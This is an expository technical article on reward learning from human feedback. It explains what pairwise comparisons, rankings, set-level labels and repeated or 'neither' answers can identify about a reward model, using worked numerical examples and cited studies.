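# Set-level labels and pairwise judgments: what each can reveal about a reward

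## Kinds of feedback and what it means to identify a reward

Reward learning is a family of methods for training an AI system toward a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People judge examples of the system's behaviour, and engineers fit a reward model to those judgments. The reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that gives each behaviour a numerical score for how good it is. A training algorithm then adjusts the system's policy, its rule for choosing what to do, to earn more of this reward. For chatbots, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe became standard around the launch of ChatGPT, used comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 prompts to train its policy, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers now run many more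 rounds of training and add rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, but they still use learned rewards.

### The unit judged and the form of the answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get mould off bathroom tiles, and the chatbot drafts four responses. Response A explains how to use diluted bleach and warns against mixing it with other cleaners. Response B gives the same method in two lines, with no warning. Response C recommends mixing bleach with vinegar, which gives off chlorine gas. Response D rewords B, so the two are near-duplicates.

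Each response is an item, meaning one behaviour to be judged. In robotics, an item is more often a trajectory, which is a recorded stretch of movement. A set, called a "bag" in some of the literature, is several items that someone judges together.

Set labels and pairwise judgments differ in both the unit judged (an item or a whole set) and the form of the answer (a label or a comparison). These can vary independently, though people often treat them as a single difference. If a reward model learns less from set labels than from comparisons in some experiment, either difference could be the reason. The grid below separates the two.

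| Form of the answer | About items | About whole sets |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute label | "C is unsafe." | "These four contain something unsafe." |
| Comparison | "A is better than B." | "A and B make a more useful pair to offer than B and D." |
| Ordering | "A, then B, then D, then C." | "A and B first, then B and D, then C and D." |
| Grouping | "B and D are alike; A is different." | "A with B amounts to the same pair as A with D." |

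Most current practice falls in the middle column. "A is better than B" is a pairwise comparison. Ordering three or more items is a ranking, and picking only the best of them is a choice from a set. "B and D are alike" is a similarity judgment, which doesn't indicate whether either response is good. The right-hand column covers set-level labels, which give one answer for a whole set, such as "contains something unsafe" or "varied enough". Someone who ranks four responses shown together is still judging the individual items, rather than the set as a whole.

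Surveys classify feedback in different ways. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides it into relations between several outputs and properties within each output, which leaves no obvious place for a property of the whole set. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sorts it by, among other things, how many instances a person judges relative to one another and how large each instance is, from a single step to a full episode. What counts as an item and what counts as a set is partly the analyst's choice. One verdict on a long trajectory is an item label if an engineer scores whole trajectories, but it is a set label if the engineer scores steps and so has to work out which step deserved the verdict. The second survey also puts similarity queries in a separate class, as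 feedback that helps a model represent behaviours before it learns any reward.

### From answers to numbers

Different feedback formats can share one mathematical treatment. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats ratings, comparisons and corrections all as choices from a set of options, some explicit and some implicit. A comparison is a choice between two trajectories, and a correction is a choice among possible changes to one trajectory. This treatment still needs an account of how rewards produce choices.

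For two items the usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo documented it in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts. Write r(A) for the reward of response A. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))].

If A has a reward of 2, B and D have rewards of 1 each, and C has a reward of −1, then under the Bradley–Terry model A beats B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 percent. This probability depends only on the difference in reward, so the win rates for A against B and B against C determine the win rate for A against C, which can be checked. If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 88 percent of the time, then A must beat C 95 percent of the time. In general, an exact Bradley–Terry reward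 exists only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of items.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to larger sets. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give both of its forms. The probability that an annotator picks A as the best of the four is

P(A best) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)) + exp(r(D))],

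which comes to 0.56 here. For a full ranking, the model repeats the choice among whatever is left. The ranking A, B, D, C has probability 0.56 (A from all four) times 0.47 (B from the remaining three) times 0.88 (D rather than C), or about 23 percent. With two items the formula turns back into Bradley–Terry. It also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds between two items do not depend on what else is on offer.

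Much of the theory for the grid comes from older fields. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining conflicting preferences into one decision, shows how a single reward handles disagreement. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under idealised conditions, a Bradley–Terry fit orders responses by Borda score, an item's average chance of being preferred to a randomly drawn rival. Learning-to-rank, known mainly from search engines, supplies methods for fitting scores to orderings, and Zhu and colleagues treat fitting a reward model as a case of it. Multiple-instance learning deals with labelling single items when only bags of items carry labels, typically on the rule that a bag is positive if at least one item in it is.

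### What unlimited data would settle

Suppose two responses to a prompt have rewards 5 and 4. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that annotators prefer the first 73 percent of the time. It predicts the same if the rewards are −5 and −6, because the prediction depends only on the difference between them. Two different rewards are observationally equivalent if they produce the same distribution of annotators' answers. A reward is identified if no other reward is observationally equivalent to it, so that unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely.

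Both terms come from econometrics. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) starts from what unlimited data of a given kind would reveal and asks whether that determines the quantity of interest. For comparisons, unlimited data would reveal the probability of each answer. In the example, these probabilities determine the gap between the two rewards but not their level. They narrow the possibilities to all pairs of the form (t + 1, t), a case Lewbel calls set identification.

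Rankings don't determine the level of the rewards either. A constant added to all four rewards in the Plackett–Luce formula cancels from the numerator and denominator. Both models identify rewards only up to such a shift, as *ResponseRank* (2025) notes, and even that requires chains of comparisons that link all the items. If annotators compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, the data contain no information about how a poem scores against a program.

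A shortage of data is a different problem from a failure of identification. With 100 comparisons and a true win rate of 73 percent, a 95 percent interval for the reward gap runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.5. With 10,000 comparisons, it runs from 0.96 to 1.04, but uncertainty about the reward's level does not shrink at all. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, takes this distinction from a 1949 article by the economist Tjalling Koopmans and concludes that more data of the same kind cannot fix a failure of identification, which requires either stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. Whether the problem is a shortage of data or a failure of identification is the first question to settle when planning a labelling budget, because the resulting errors in the reward model can look the same.

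What feedback can identify about a reward depends more on assumptions than is obvious. The gap of 1 in the example has a definite size only because Bradley–Terry holds the amount of noise in people's answers fixed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lets each response have its own spread of opinion. The scale then becomes arbitrary too, because doubling every reward and every spread doesn't change the answers the model predicts.

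A harder ambiguity is what the fitted number measures. Annotators may attend to only part of the difference between two responses and otherwise fall back on a default, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that comparisons alone cannot separate reward, attention and default, because a range of mixtures fits the same answers equally well unless the analyst assumes something more about one of them. A 73 percent win rate for A over B could come from a reward gap of 1 and full attention, from a gap of 2 and half the attention, or from no gap and a habitual taste for longer answers. When a default behaves like a score attached to each response, Bradley–Terry can represent it perfectly, so it becomes part of the fitted reward.

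### When both responses are bad

If zero separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones, the pair (5, 4) holds two good responses and the pair (−5, −6) holds two bad ones. No number of comparisons can show an engineer which pair they have. Fixing the level by convention does not help. Centring each pair on zero, for example, turns both into (0.5, −0.5), so the two bad responses look like one passable answer and one slightly poor one.

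This is harmless for some purposes. The usual RLHF objective rewards the policy for high scores and penalises it for drifting from its starting point, and in the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues set out, a constant added to the score of every response to a prompt cancels out. The constant does matter when someone uses the score to judge whether a response is acceptable. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score, which may be only the least bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that the number of unacceptable responses accepted this way more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32.

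Their remedy is to let annotators reject every response. Rejection becomes one more option in the Plackett–Luce formula, with its reward set to zero, so a response's reward shows how far it is above or below the bar for acceptance. This distinguishes the two pairs, because annotators would reject both responses about 0.5 percent of the time under (5, 4) and about 99 percent under (−5, −6). In Rho and Lee's experiments, a reward model with this option and a calibrated cut-off reduced such failures by 70 percent. One existing dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, already offered annotators the answer "Neither response is valid", which is a set-level label on a set of two, but preprocessing removed those cases and the evidence they gave about the level of the rewards.

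Resampling the data can easily spoil the fix. If annotators reject both responses in 10 percent of cases and an engineer resamples the data so that rejections make up half, Rho and Lee's bias formula gives a shift of about −2.2 in every estimated reward, so a response with a true reward of 2 counts as unacceptable.

Absolute labels on single items can also supply a level. Safe RLHF, a method that Jiang and colleagues describe, labels each response safe or unsafe and trains the safety score so that the two kinds fall on opposite sides of zero. Fang and colleagues ask whether a response exceeds each of two thresholds, and prove that the two answers determine its average reward and its spread. If 84 percent of judgments put a response above a threshold of 0 and 50 percent put it above a threshold of 1, its average and standard deviation are both 1. In their experiments, however, the labels came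 from scores by other reward models or judges, with the thresholds at fixed quantiles of those scores. Such thresholds show where a response ranks in the dataset, so a response could exceed the upper one and still be poor if most of the others are poor.

The missing level also matters when engineers select training data from many prompts at once. Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so their comparisons do not determine the constant that could be added to all of a prompt's scores. A reject option does not put all prompts on one scale either, since people set a higher bar for a factual question than for a creative one. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled responses from the HelpSteer dataset, selected the 30 percent that each of six reward models scored highest, and averaged the helpfulness ratings, from 0 to 4, that annotators had given them. It then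 repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt, which changes no comparison within a prompt. The average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The original scores had beaten random selection by 0.37 to 0.50 points. Three of the six models had learned from pairwise preferences, so their prompt-level scores carried useful information that the comparisons had not determined. That information presumably came from pretraining or from the way the networks generalise, and another model may not have it.

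Researchers can use ratings to supply that information deliberately. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise matched models with and without a term that pulls each prompt's average score toward its average human rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the model without the term was slightly more accurate at ordering responses within a prompt (76.1 percent against 75.3). But the responses it selected had ratings 0.12 points lower, so a benchmark that tests only comparisons within a prompt would have given the higher score to the model that was worse at selecting responses.

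## Collecting pairwise comparisons

A dataset of pairwise comparisons is usually a list of triplets, each containing a prompt, the response an annotator preferred and the response the annotator rejected. However long the list is, it determines only one probability for each pair that annotators compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call these probabilities the conditional preference distribution. Each one is calculated by counting. If response A beat B in 700 triplets and lost in 300, the probability that A is preferred to B is 700 / (700 + 300), or 70 percent. This calculation requires no assumptions about rewards or how people make decisions. An engineer introduces a reward only to summarise the probabilities or to predict the result for a pair that nobody has compared.

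### When a reward can represent the probabilities

The Bradley–Terry model gives a response the same reward whichever rival it meets. For this to work, according to Pukdee and colleagues, every response needs a positive number h such that, for each pair,

(times A beat B) / (times B beat A) = h(A) / h(B).

The reward is then the logarithm of h. In the example, h(A) is 2.33 times h(B), which gives a reward gap of 0.85.

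The condition fails when some pairs are easier to judge than others for reasons unrelated to quality. Suppose two responses are identical except that one has a spelling mistake. Annotators might prefer the clean copy 95 percent of the time, while each copy wins half its comparisons against a very different third response. The clean copy's h must then equal the other copy's to fit the results against the third response, but be 19 times as large to fit the direct comparison.

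The condition always holds if the winners and losers come from two independent sources. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winning source to its probability under the losing one. Developers can arrange this by having one generator write "good" responses and another write "bad" ones. Bradley–Terry will fit such data perfectly, but that is no evidence that the reward measures quality, because it only measures how typical a response is of the first generator rather than the second. If the first uses bullet points in 40 percent of its responses and the second in 10 percent, and they otherwise write alike, then using bullet points adds log(0.4/0.1) − log(0.6/0.9), or about 1.8, to the reward, even if no reader likes them.

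### What fitting recovers when no reward fits

Engineers normally choose the reward that makes the recorded answers most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no reward matches the true preference probabilities, this procedure finds the one whose predictions are closest to them on average. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The average weights each pair by how often annotators compared it, so the fitted reward depends on the choice of comparisons as well as on people's preferences.

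How often each pair is compared can have a large effect on the fitted reward. Suppose annotators prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each 70 percent of the time. If they compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. If 80 percent of the comparisons are between X and Y, and 10 percent go to each of the other pairs, the best fit ranks X first, then Z, then Y. It predicts that X beats Z 58 percent of the time, although annotators prefer Z to X 70 percent of the time. With the same preferences, moving the 80 percent to Y and Z puts Y first, and moving it to Z and X puts Z first.

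Adding near-duplicates of one response changes the weights in the same way. When the misfit comes from disagreement between people, the fitting procedure acts as a voting rule, even if no one intended it to.

Engineers can test for this by collecting a few hundred judgments on each pair within some groups of three responses, then comparing the observed win rates with the fitted ones. They should also record how often annotators saw each pair, since they can't interpret a poor fit without it. Another option is to model the whole distribution of triplets instead of a reward. Pukdee and colleagues show that this can recover circular preferences if the model is flexible enough. But standard RLHF needs a single score to maximise, which circular preferences don't provide.

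### Which pairs to compare

Even when a reward does fit, some schedules for collecting comparisons reveal it much faster than others. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the difference to two quantities. One is the margin, the true reward gap between two responses. A large margin helps because a moderate error in the estimates cannot reverse it. The other is connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons link all the responses.

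Connectivity is zero when the responses fall into groups that nobody compares with each other, such as poems and programs. It can also be very low even when comparisons link all the responses. If 16 responses are arranged in a row and annotators compare only neighbours, the two ends are linked through 15 separate estimates, whose errors add up. Comparing all 120 possible pairs equally often makes connectivity about 52 times higher for the same number of answers, and the bound that Pukdee and colleagues prove on the squared error falls by the same factor.

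The experiments used simulated data with 16 items and varied how the losing responses were chosen. Drawing them almost entirely from either the worst items or the best gave low connectivity and poor accuracy. This matters for anyone who pairs good responses with obviously terrible ones, because such pairs leave the order among the good responses weakly determined. When the true gaps between items were small, however, a better-connected schedule made little difference to accuracy. The theory is also of limited help in planning, because the size of the gaps is part of what the engineer is trying to find out.

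### Comparing trajectories

A trajectory is made up of many transitions, each a move from one state to the next. The reward assigns a number to each transition, and the trajectory's return is the sum of those numbers, usually discounted by a factor of γ per step. Annotators compare whole trajectories, but the engineer wants a reward for individual transitions, so these comparisons leave more room for ambiguity than comparisons of single responses.

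*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies exactly which changes to a reward leave the comparisons unchanged. It assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the return in place of the reward, and that the amount of noise in their answers is known. The result depends on what people compare.

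If they compare complete trajectories from the starting states, two kinds of change make no difference. The reward can take any value on transitions that no trajectory can reach. It can also undergo potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a robot goes from a door through a corridor to a desk, with γ = 0.9, and Φ is 10 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere. Shaping adds 9 to the reward for entering the corridor and subtracts 10 from the reward for leaving it. The subtraction comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 9 and the two cancel. In general, shaping shifts the return of every trajectory by an amount that depends only on its starting state, so comparisons stay the same as long as all starting states have the same Φ.

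An engineer inspecting this reward step by step might conclude that the corridor is valuable in itself, and no comparison of complete trajectories could show otherwise. But potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so it does no harm if the reward is used only to train a policy. The unreachable transitions are more of a concern, because if the robot later moves to a building where it can reach them, its reward there depends on how the learning algorithm happened to generalise.

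Comparisons between fragments of trajectories can determine much more. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between fragments of every length determine the reward of every possible transition, including its level. This works because the fragments include an empty one, with a return of zero. If annotators prefer some transition to the empty fragment 73 percent of the time, its reward must be about 1. The empty fragment therefore fixes the level of the reward, as the option to reject every response does, though it is hard to see how an annotator would compare a transition with nothing.

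These results rely on people making mistakes. Under Bradley–Terry, the error rate reveals how much better one trajectory is than another, but someone who never errs gives the same answer whether the difference is small or large. Error-free comparisons would therefore leave the reward more ambiguous than noisy ones. Skalse and colleagues point out that this depends on the noise taking the exact form they assume, and that many other forms would not reveal the size of the difference.

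### Judging by return or by regret

People may not judge a fragment by its return at all. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two accounts of what they do. Under the partial return model, people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. Under the regret model, they prefer the segment that stays closer to the best possible behaviour. If the outcome of each move is certain, the regret of a segment is

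regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)],

where V is the highest total reward obtainable from a state onward. In other words, regret measures how much worse off the agent is than if it had acted optimally.

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step gives a reward of −1. In one segment it drives two steps toward the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people choose each one half the time. The first segment has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that people choose the first segment 98 percent of the time, which is surely closer to what people would do.

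Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons lead to a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. This is a weaker standard than fixing the reward uniquely, but it is enough for training a policy. The regret preference model meets this standard. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the segments people rank highest are exactly the optimal ones. Those segments show which actions are best in each state, and therefore which policies are optimal. This holds even if people never make mistakes.

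Partial return fails in several situations. One is a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is better, since its average is 0.5. If the prize is 9 instead, the average is −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, someone who compares outcomes without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so the comparisons don't reveal which action is right. Asking about the gamble itself solves this problem. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between lotteries over trajectories determine the relative sizes of returns.

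Even when answers are noisy, comparisons can fail to reveal the level of the reward. Adding 2 to the reward for every step of the van's journey changes it from −1 to 1, and the best policy is then to drive around forever. If both segments in every comparison have the same number of steps, the addition cancels and nobody's answers change. This is consistent with the result that fragments determine the reward completely, because that result allows fragments of different lengths, while Knox and colleagues compare segments of equal length. An engineer who believes that people judge by partial return could therefore learn the level by comparing segments of different lengths, but one who uses clips of a fixed length has to supply it some other way.

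Comparisons of single-step segments also leave the discount factor undetermined, because there are no later rewards to discount. Much reward learning for chatbots treats a whole response as one step. This is fine if the conversation ends there, but not if the system should weigh a good answer now against a better conversation later.

Knox and colleagues tested whether people judge behaviour by regret. They taught subjects recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game with known rewards, including 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the partial return model did, and it also led to better policies. This was true even though the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons to help the partial return model, which produced policies worse than random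 movement without them. They had designed the game so that bad behaviour was easy to spot but the best route was not, which makes the result more convincing, because regret assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour. However, the study used only one small grid game, and its players had learned the rewards beforehand. Someone judging an expert's work in an unfamiliar field may have little idea what the optimal behaviour would have been.

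The regret and partial return models give identical predictions when two segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there, but short clips of a robot and replies in the middle of a conversation do not.

### Three explanations for a split vote

A preference probability of 70 percent for a pair can arise from very different groups of people. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gives a typical example. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4 percent of the time. The paper treats this as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of any model trained on the labels, and attributes most of its own model's remaining error to truly ambiguous samples.

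A model can predict one expert's answer more often than two experts agree with each other. If annotators split 70–30 on a pair, two of them agree 58 percent of the time, but a model that always predicts the majority answer is right 70 percent of the time. When experts agree 71.4 percent of the time, the highest possible accuracy in predicting one expert's answer is between 71 and 83 percent, depending on how the splits vary across pairs. The model's accuracy was below this range, at 65.7 percent. The experts could have disagreed because the reports were ambiguous, or equally because they firmly wanted different things.

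Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that votes reveal little about why people chose as they did. A 50–50 split between A and B fits at least three populations. Everyone may be unsure and choose differently from one occasion to the next. Half may firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. Or nobody may have a preference, and people choose at random because they are required to choose. Bradley–Terry gives A and B equal rewards in all three cases.

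Their analysis uses three quantities for each pair:

- μ is the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B. If people without a preference choose at random, it equals A's share of the vote minus B's.
- α is the probability that a person has no preference between the two.
- τ measures persistent disagreement. Give each person a leaning from −1 (always prefers B) to 1 (always prefers A), with 0 for someone who favours neither on average. Then τ is the variance of these leanings across people.

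Forced choices determine μ and nothing else. The other two can take any values, zero or above, that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

The limits exist because a person's leaning cannot be stronger than the share of the time that they have a preference. Someone who has no preference 60 percent of the time has a leaning of at most 0.4 in either direction. Averaging this bound over everyone gives the first limit, and the second follows because the square of a leaning is never larger than its absolute value.

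For a 70–30 split, μ is 0.4, so α can be anything up to 0.6 and τ anything up to 0.84 − α. The corners of this region correspond to four quite different groups of people. In this example, A is the answer about bathroom mould that warns against mixing cleaners, and B is the shorter one without the warning.

| Who is behind the 70–30 vote | α | τ | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees |
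|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure and picks A 70% of the time | 0 | 0 | 42% | 42% |
| 70% always prefer A, 30% always prefer B | 0 | 0.84 | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always prefer A, 60% never have a preference | 0.6 | 0.24 | 42% | 30% |
| Everyone prefers A 40% of the time and otherwise has no preference | 0.6 | 0 | 42% | 42% |

These cases call for different responses. If people are unsure, it makes sense to average their answers. If they fall into two firm camps, the system might give some users a short answer and others a fuller one. If most people have no preference, the engineer needs to ask a better question or leave the pair out. But forced choices can't distinguish these cases, so any rule that uses only those choices to decide between two of them will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

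The limits above assume that people with no preference choose each response equally often. If they have another default, such as picking the longer answer, the vote may not even show which response people prefer. Suppose 30 percent of annotators prefer the shorter answer, and the other 70 percent have no preference but always pick the longer one. The longer answer wins the vote 70–30, although everyone with a preference prefers the shorter one.

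### Asking twice and allowing "neither"

Saravanan and colleagues show that two additions to the form are enough to determine τ and α.

1. Show the pair to many different people and have each choose one response. Calculate how often two people disagree. For a 70–30 split, this is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 percent.
2. Ask some of the same people again later, with the order of the responses reversed. Count how often they contradict their first answer.
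3. Subtract the second rate from the first and double the result. This is τ. If people contradict themselves 12 percent of the time, τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0.12), or 0.6.
4. Give another group the option of answering "neither". The share who choose it is α.
5. If α is high, improve the question or set the pair aside. If α is low but τ is high, treat the disagreement as a lasting difference between people. If both are low, average the answers.

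Step 3 works because uncertainty makes people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. Any extra disagreement between people must come from lasting differences between them.

Repeat questions and a "neither" option each fail to separate some of the groups in the table. Repeat questions cannot separate the first group from the fourth, because people who are unsure contradict themselves as often as people who toss a coin. A "neither" option cannot separate the first group from the second, because no one in either group would choose it. An engineer can combine the two by asking the same people twice, with "neither" available both times. This also shows whether indifference is a lasting trait of certain people, and whether those people lean one way when they do choose.

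The procedure assumes that a person's second answer depends only on their lasting views, not on their first answer. This assumption fails if people remember what they said and repeat it. Suppose everyone is unsure, as in the first row of the table, but repeats their first answer from memory half the time. They then contradict themselves 21 percent of the time instead of 42, which gives a τ of 0.42 when the true value is zero. If people's views change between sessions, the estimate of τ is too low.

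A long delay reduces the effect of memory, and reversing the order exposes people who pick whichever response comes first, because they contradict themselves every time. If people contradict themselves more often than they contradict each other, the formula gives a negative τ. A variance can't be negative, so this result indicates a flaw in the procedure. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both precautions when asking people to rate the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and no second rating differed from the first by more than one point. Annotators agreed with each other much less than with themselves, especially about similarity of meaning, so their differences may well have been persistent. However, they rated similarity rather than preference, and a one-point difference on this scale is not trivial.

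The little evidence available suggests that preferences are less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. Where they had first called a response only "slightly better", the figure was 17 out of 29, or 59 percent. Not every change was a reversal, since participants could also answer "about the same". The researchers therefore tested models only on the "much better" preferences. These labels are cleaner, but a model that does well on them may still judge close comparisons poorly.

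The difference between these repeat rates and the rate of disagreement between experts in the study of research reports is meaningful only if both rates come from the same pairs and the same population.

"Neither" can also mean that the two responses are equally good, that they can't be compared, or that both are unacceptable. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a single button for ties and incomparable pairs reveals only their combined share, while separate buttons reveal the share of each. Rejecting both responses should have its own button, because it helps determine the reward's level. Knox and colleagues offered both "same" and "can't tell", and counted "same" as half a vote for each segment. They discarded the "can't tell" answers, which may have removed some evidence about where their subjects found the task hard.

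A high τ does not show why people differ. The 30 percent who always choose the short cleaning advice may value brevity, or they may not know that mixing bleach with other cleaners is dangerous. Both causes produce persistent disagreement, but only the first is a reason to give people different answers, so it helps to ask some annotators to explain their choice. τ also does not show how many groups there are or what each group wants across many questions. Recovering that mixture of preferences requires more informative responses from annotators, such as rankings.

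### How many repeats are needed

The theory guarantees the right decision for every pair only with a very large number of answers. Saravanan and colleagues set a threshold for τ and another for α, and define the margin Γ as the smallest distance between any pair's true value and the relevant threshold. For Q questions and a probability δ of making any mistake, it is enough to collect

(32 / Γ²) × log(6Q / δ)

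repeated answers per question. With a margin of 0.1, 100 questions and a 5 percent chance of error, the logarithm is 9.39 and the total is about 30,000 repeats for each question. The same guarantee asks for about 120,000 ordinary forced choices per question and 1,900 answers with "neither" available. Across 100 questions, the repeats alone come to 3 million.

Their simulation used between 2 and 64 repeats per question, with 512 forced choices. These figures are far below 30,000 partly because the proof gives a number that is sufficient but much larger than necessary. For example, it requires each estimate to fall within half the margin of the true value, although any estimate within the full margin would lead to the same decision. Correcting this alone reduces the requirement to about 7,500. A rough calculation with the normal distribution, assuming plenty of forced choices, suggests about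 1,200 repeats per question for 100 questions, or about 400 for a single question.

The simulation also had an easier target, since it measured the share of questions decided correctly, whereas the guarantee covers all questions at once. Its margins were 0.13 or more, and the simulated annotators did not remember their earlier answers. Even so, with 64 repeats the estimate of τ has a standard error of about 0.12, so a question with almost no persistent disagreement (τ = 0.02) would cross the simulation's threshold of 0.15 about one time in seven.

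Few projects could collect even 400 repeats for each pair, but estimating the average τ over a whole dataset takes far fewer answers per pair. The subtraction in step 3 also works for averages, so each pair needs only one answer from a second person and one repeat from the first. With 1,000 pairs, these 2,000 extra answers give the average τ to within about 0.09. A team can then tell whether its annotators mostly waver or mostly hold different views, but not on which pairs their views differ. It could then collect more repeats for the few pairs where the decision matters most, such as those about safety.

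## Asking for a ranking or a choice among three or more

A 50–50 vote may come from two groups with opposite preferences, such as users who like detailed answers and users who like short ones just as strongly. Asking each person more than once can show whether this is the case. If each person answers only once, comparing pairs can't show it, but including a third answer in the question can.

### How opposite tastes cancel

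Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that pairs hide this kind of split when rewards are linear in known features of a response. A person's reward for a response is then β · ψ, where ψ lists the response's features and β lists how much the person values each one. In the example the only feature is detail, and β is positive for people who like it and negative for people who don't. Under Bradley–Terry, a person prefers an answer with d more units of detail with probability σ(βd), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If half the population has taste β and half has −β, the share who prefer the more detailed answer is

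½σ(βd) + ½σ(−βd) = ½,

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). This is true of every pair and every β, so even unlimited votes would not show whether the two camps feel strongly, mildly or not at all.

Opposite tastes partly cancel when the split is uneven. If 60 percent of people have β = 1 and 40 percent have β = −1, they vote exactly like a population in which 20 percent have β = 1 and 80 percent don't care. When two answers differ by one unit of detail, the more detailed one gets 54.6 percent of the votes in both cases. In this model, one comparison per person reveals only how far each taste outnumbers its opposite. Here the excess is 20 percent, and the other 80 percent could have any mix of tastes in which opposites balance. Tastes that differ without being opposites don't cancel, so if some people care only about detail and others only about politeness, pairwise comparisons can in principle reveal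 both groups.

### What a third answer adds

Now show each person a short, a medium and a long answer, with features −1, 0 and 1, and ask which is best. According to the Plackett–Luce formula, someone with taste β picks the medium answer with probability

1 / [exp(−β) + 1 + exp(β)].

This is the same for β and −β, so the two groups no longer cancel out. Both rank the medium answer second, and its share falls as their preferences get stronger.

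| Tastes, in equal halves | Any pair | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (nobody cares) | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| β = 1 and β = −1 | 50–50 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| β = 2 and β = −2 | 50–50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |

One set of three answers can't determine every mixture of tastes. The medium answer also gets 24 percent if 59 percent of people are indifferent and the rest split evenly between β = 2 and β = −2. An engineer can distinguish this population from the one in the middle row by moving the answers further apart. With features −2, 0 and 2, the medium answer gets 12 percent in the middle row's population and 20 percent in the population with 59 percent indifferent.

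Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, prove that with enough variation of this kind, choices determine the whole distribution of β, whatever its shape. Each person needs to make only one choice. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, the theorem has four conditions:

- Each choice is from at least three options.
- The features of every option vary over a region that includes zero, in all directions. The region can be small.
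- People's tastes are independent of the options they see.
- The average of |β| to the power l, written m(l), is finite for every l and does not grow too fast. Formally, the sum of m(l)^(−1/l) over all l must be infinite, which is true of normal, uniform and exponential distributions.

The proof needs the last condition because it recovers the distribution from averages of the powers of β. In the example, if the features are −t, 0 and t, with t small, the medium answer's share is about 1/3 − t² × (average of β²) / 9. How fast this share falls as t grows therefore gives the average of β², which measures how strong tastes are regardless of their direction. Votes on pairs depend only on the averages of odd powers (β, β³ and so on), which are all zero when opposite camps balance.

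The other conditions affect how to collect the data. Sets of answers that differ only in length can't reveal preferences about tone. Independence fails if annotators write their own prompts and those who like detail ask harder questions. Randomly assigning prompts and responses to annotators avoids this.

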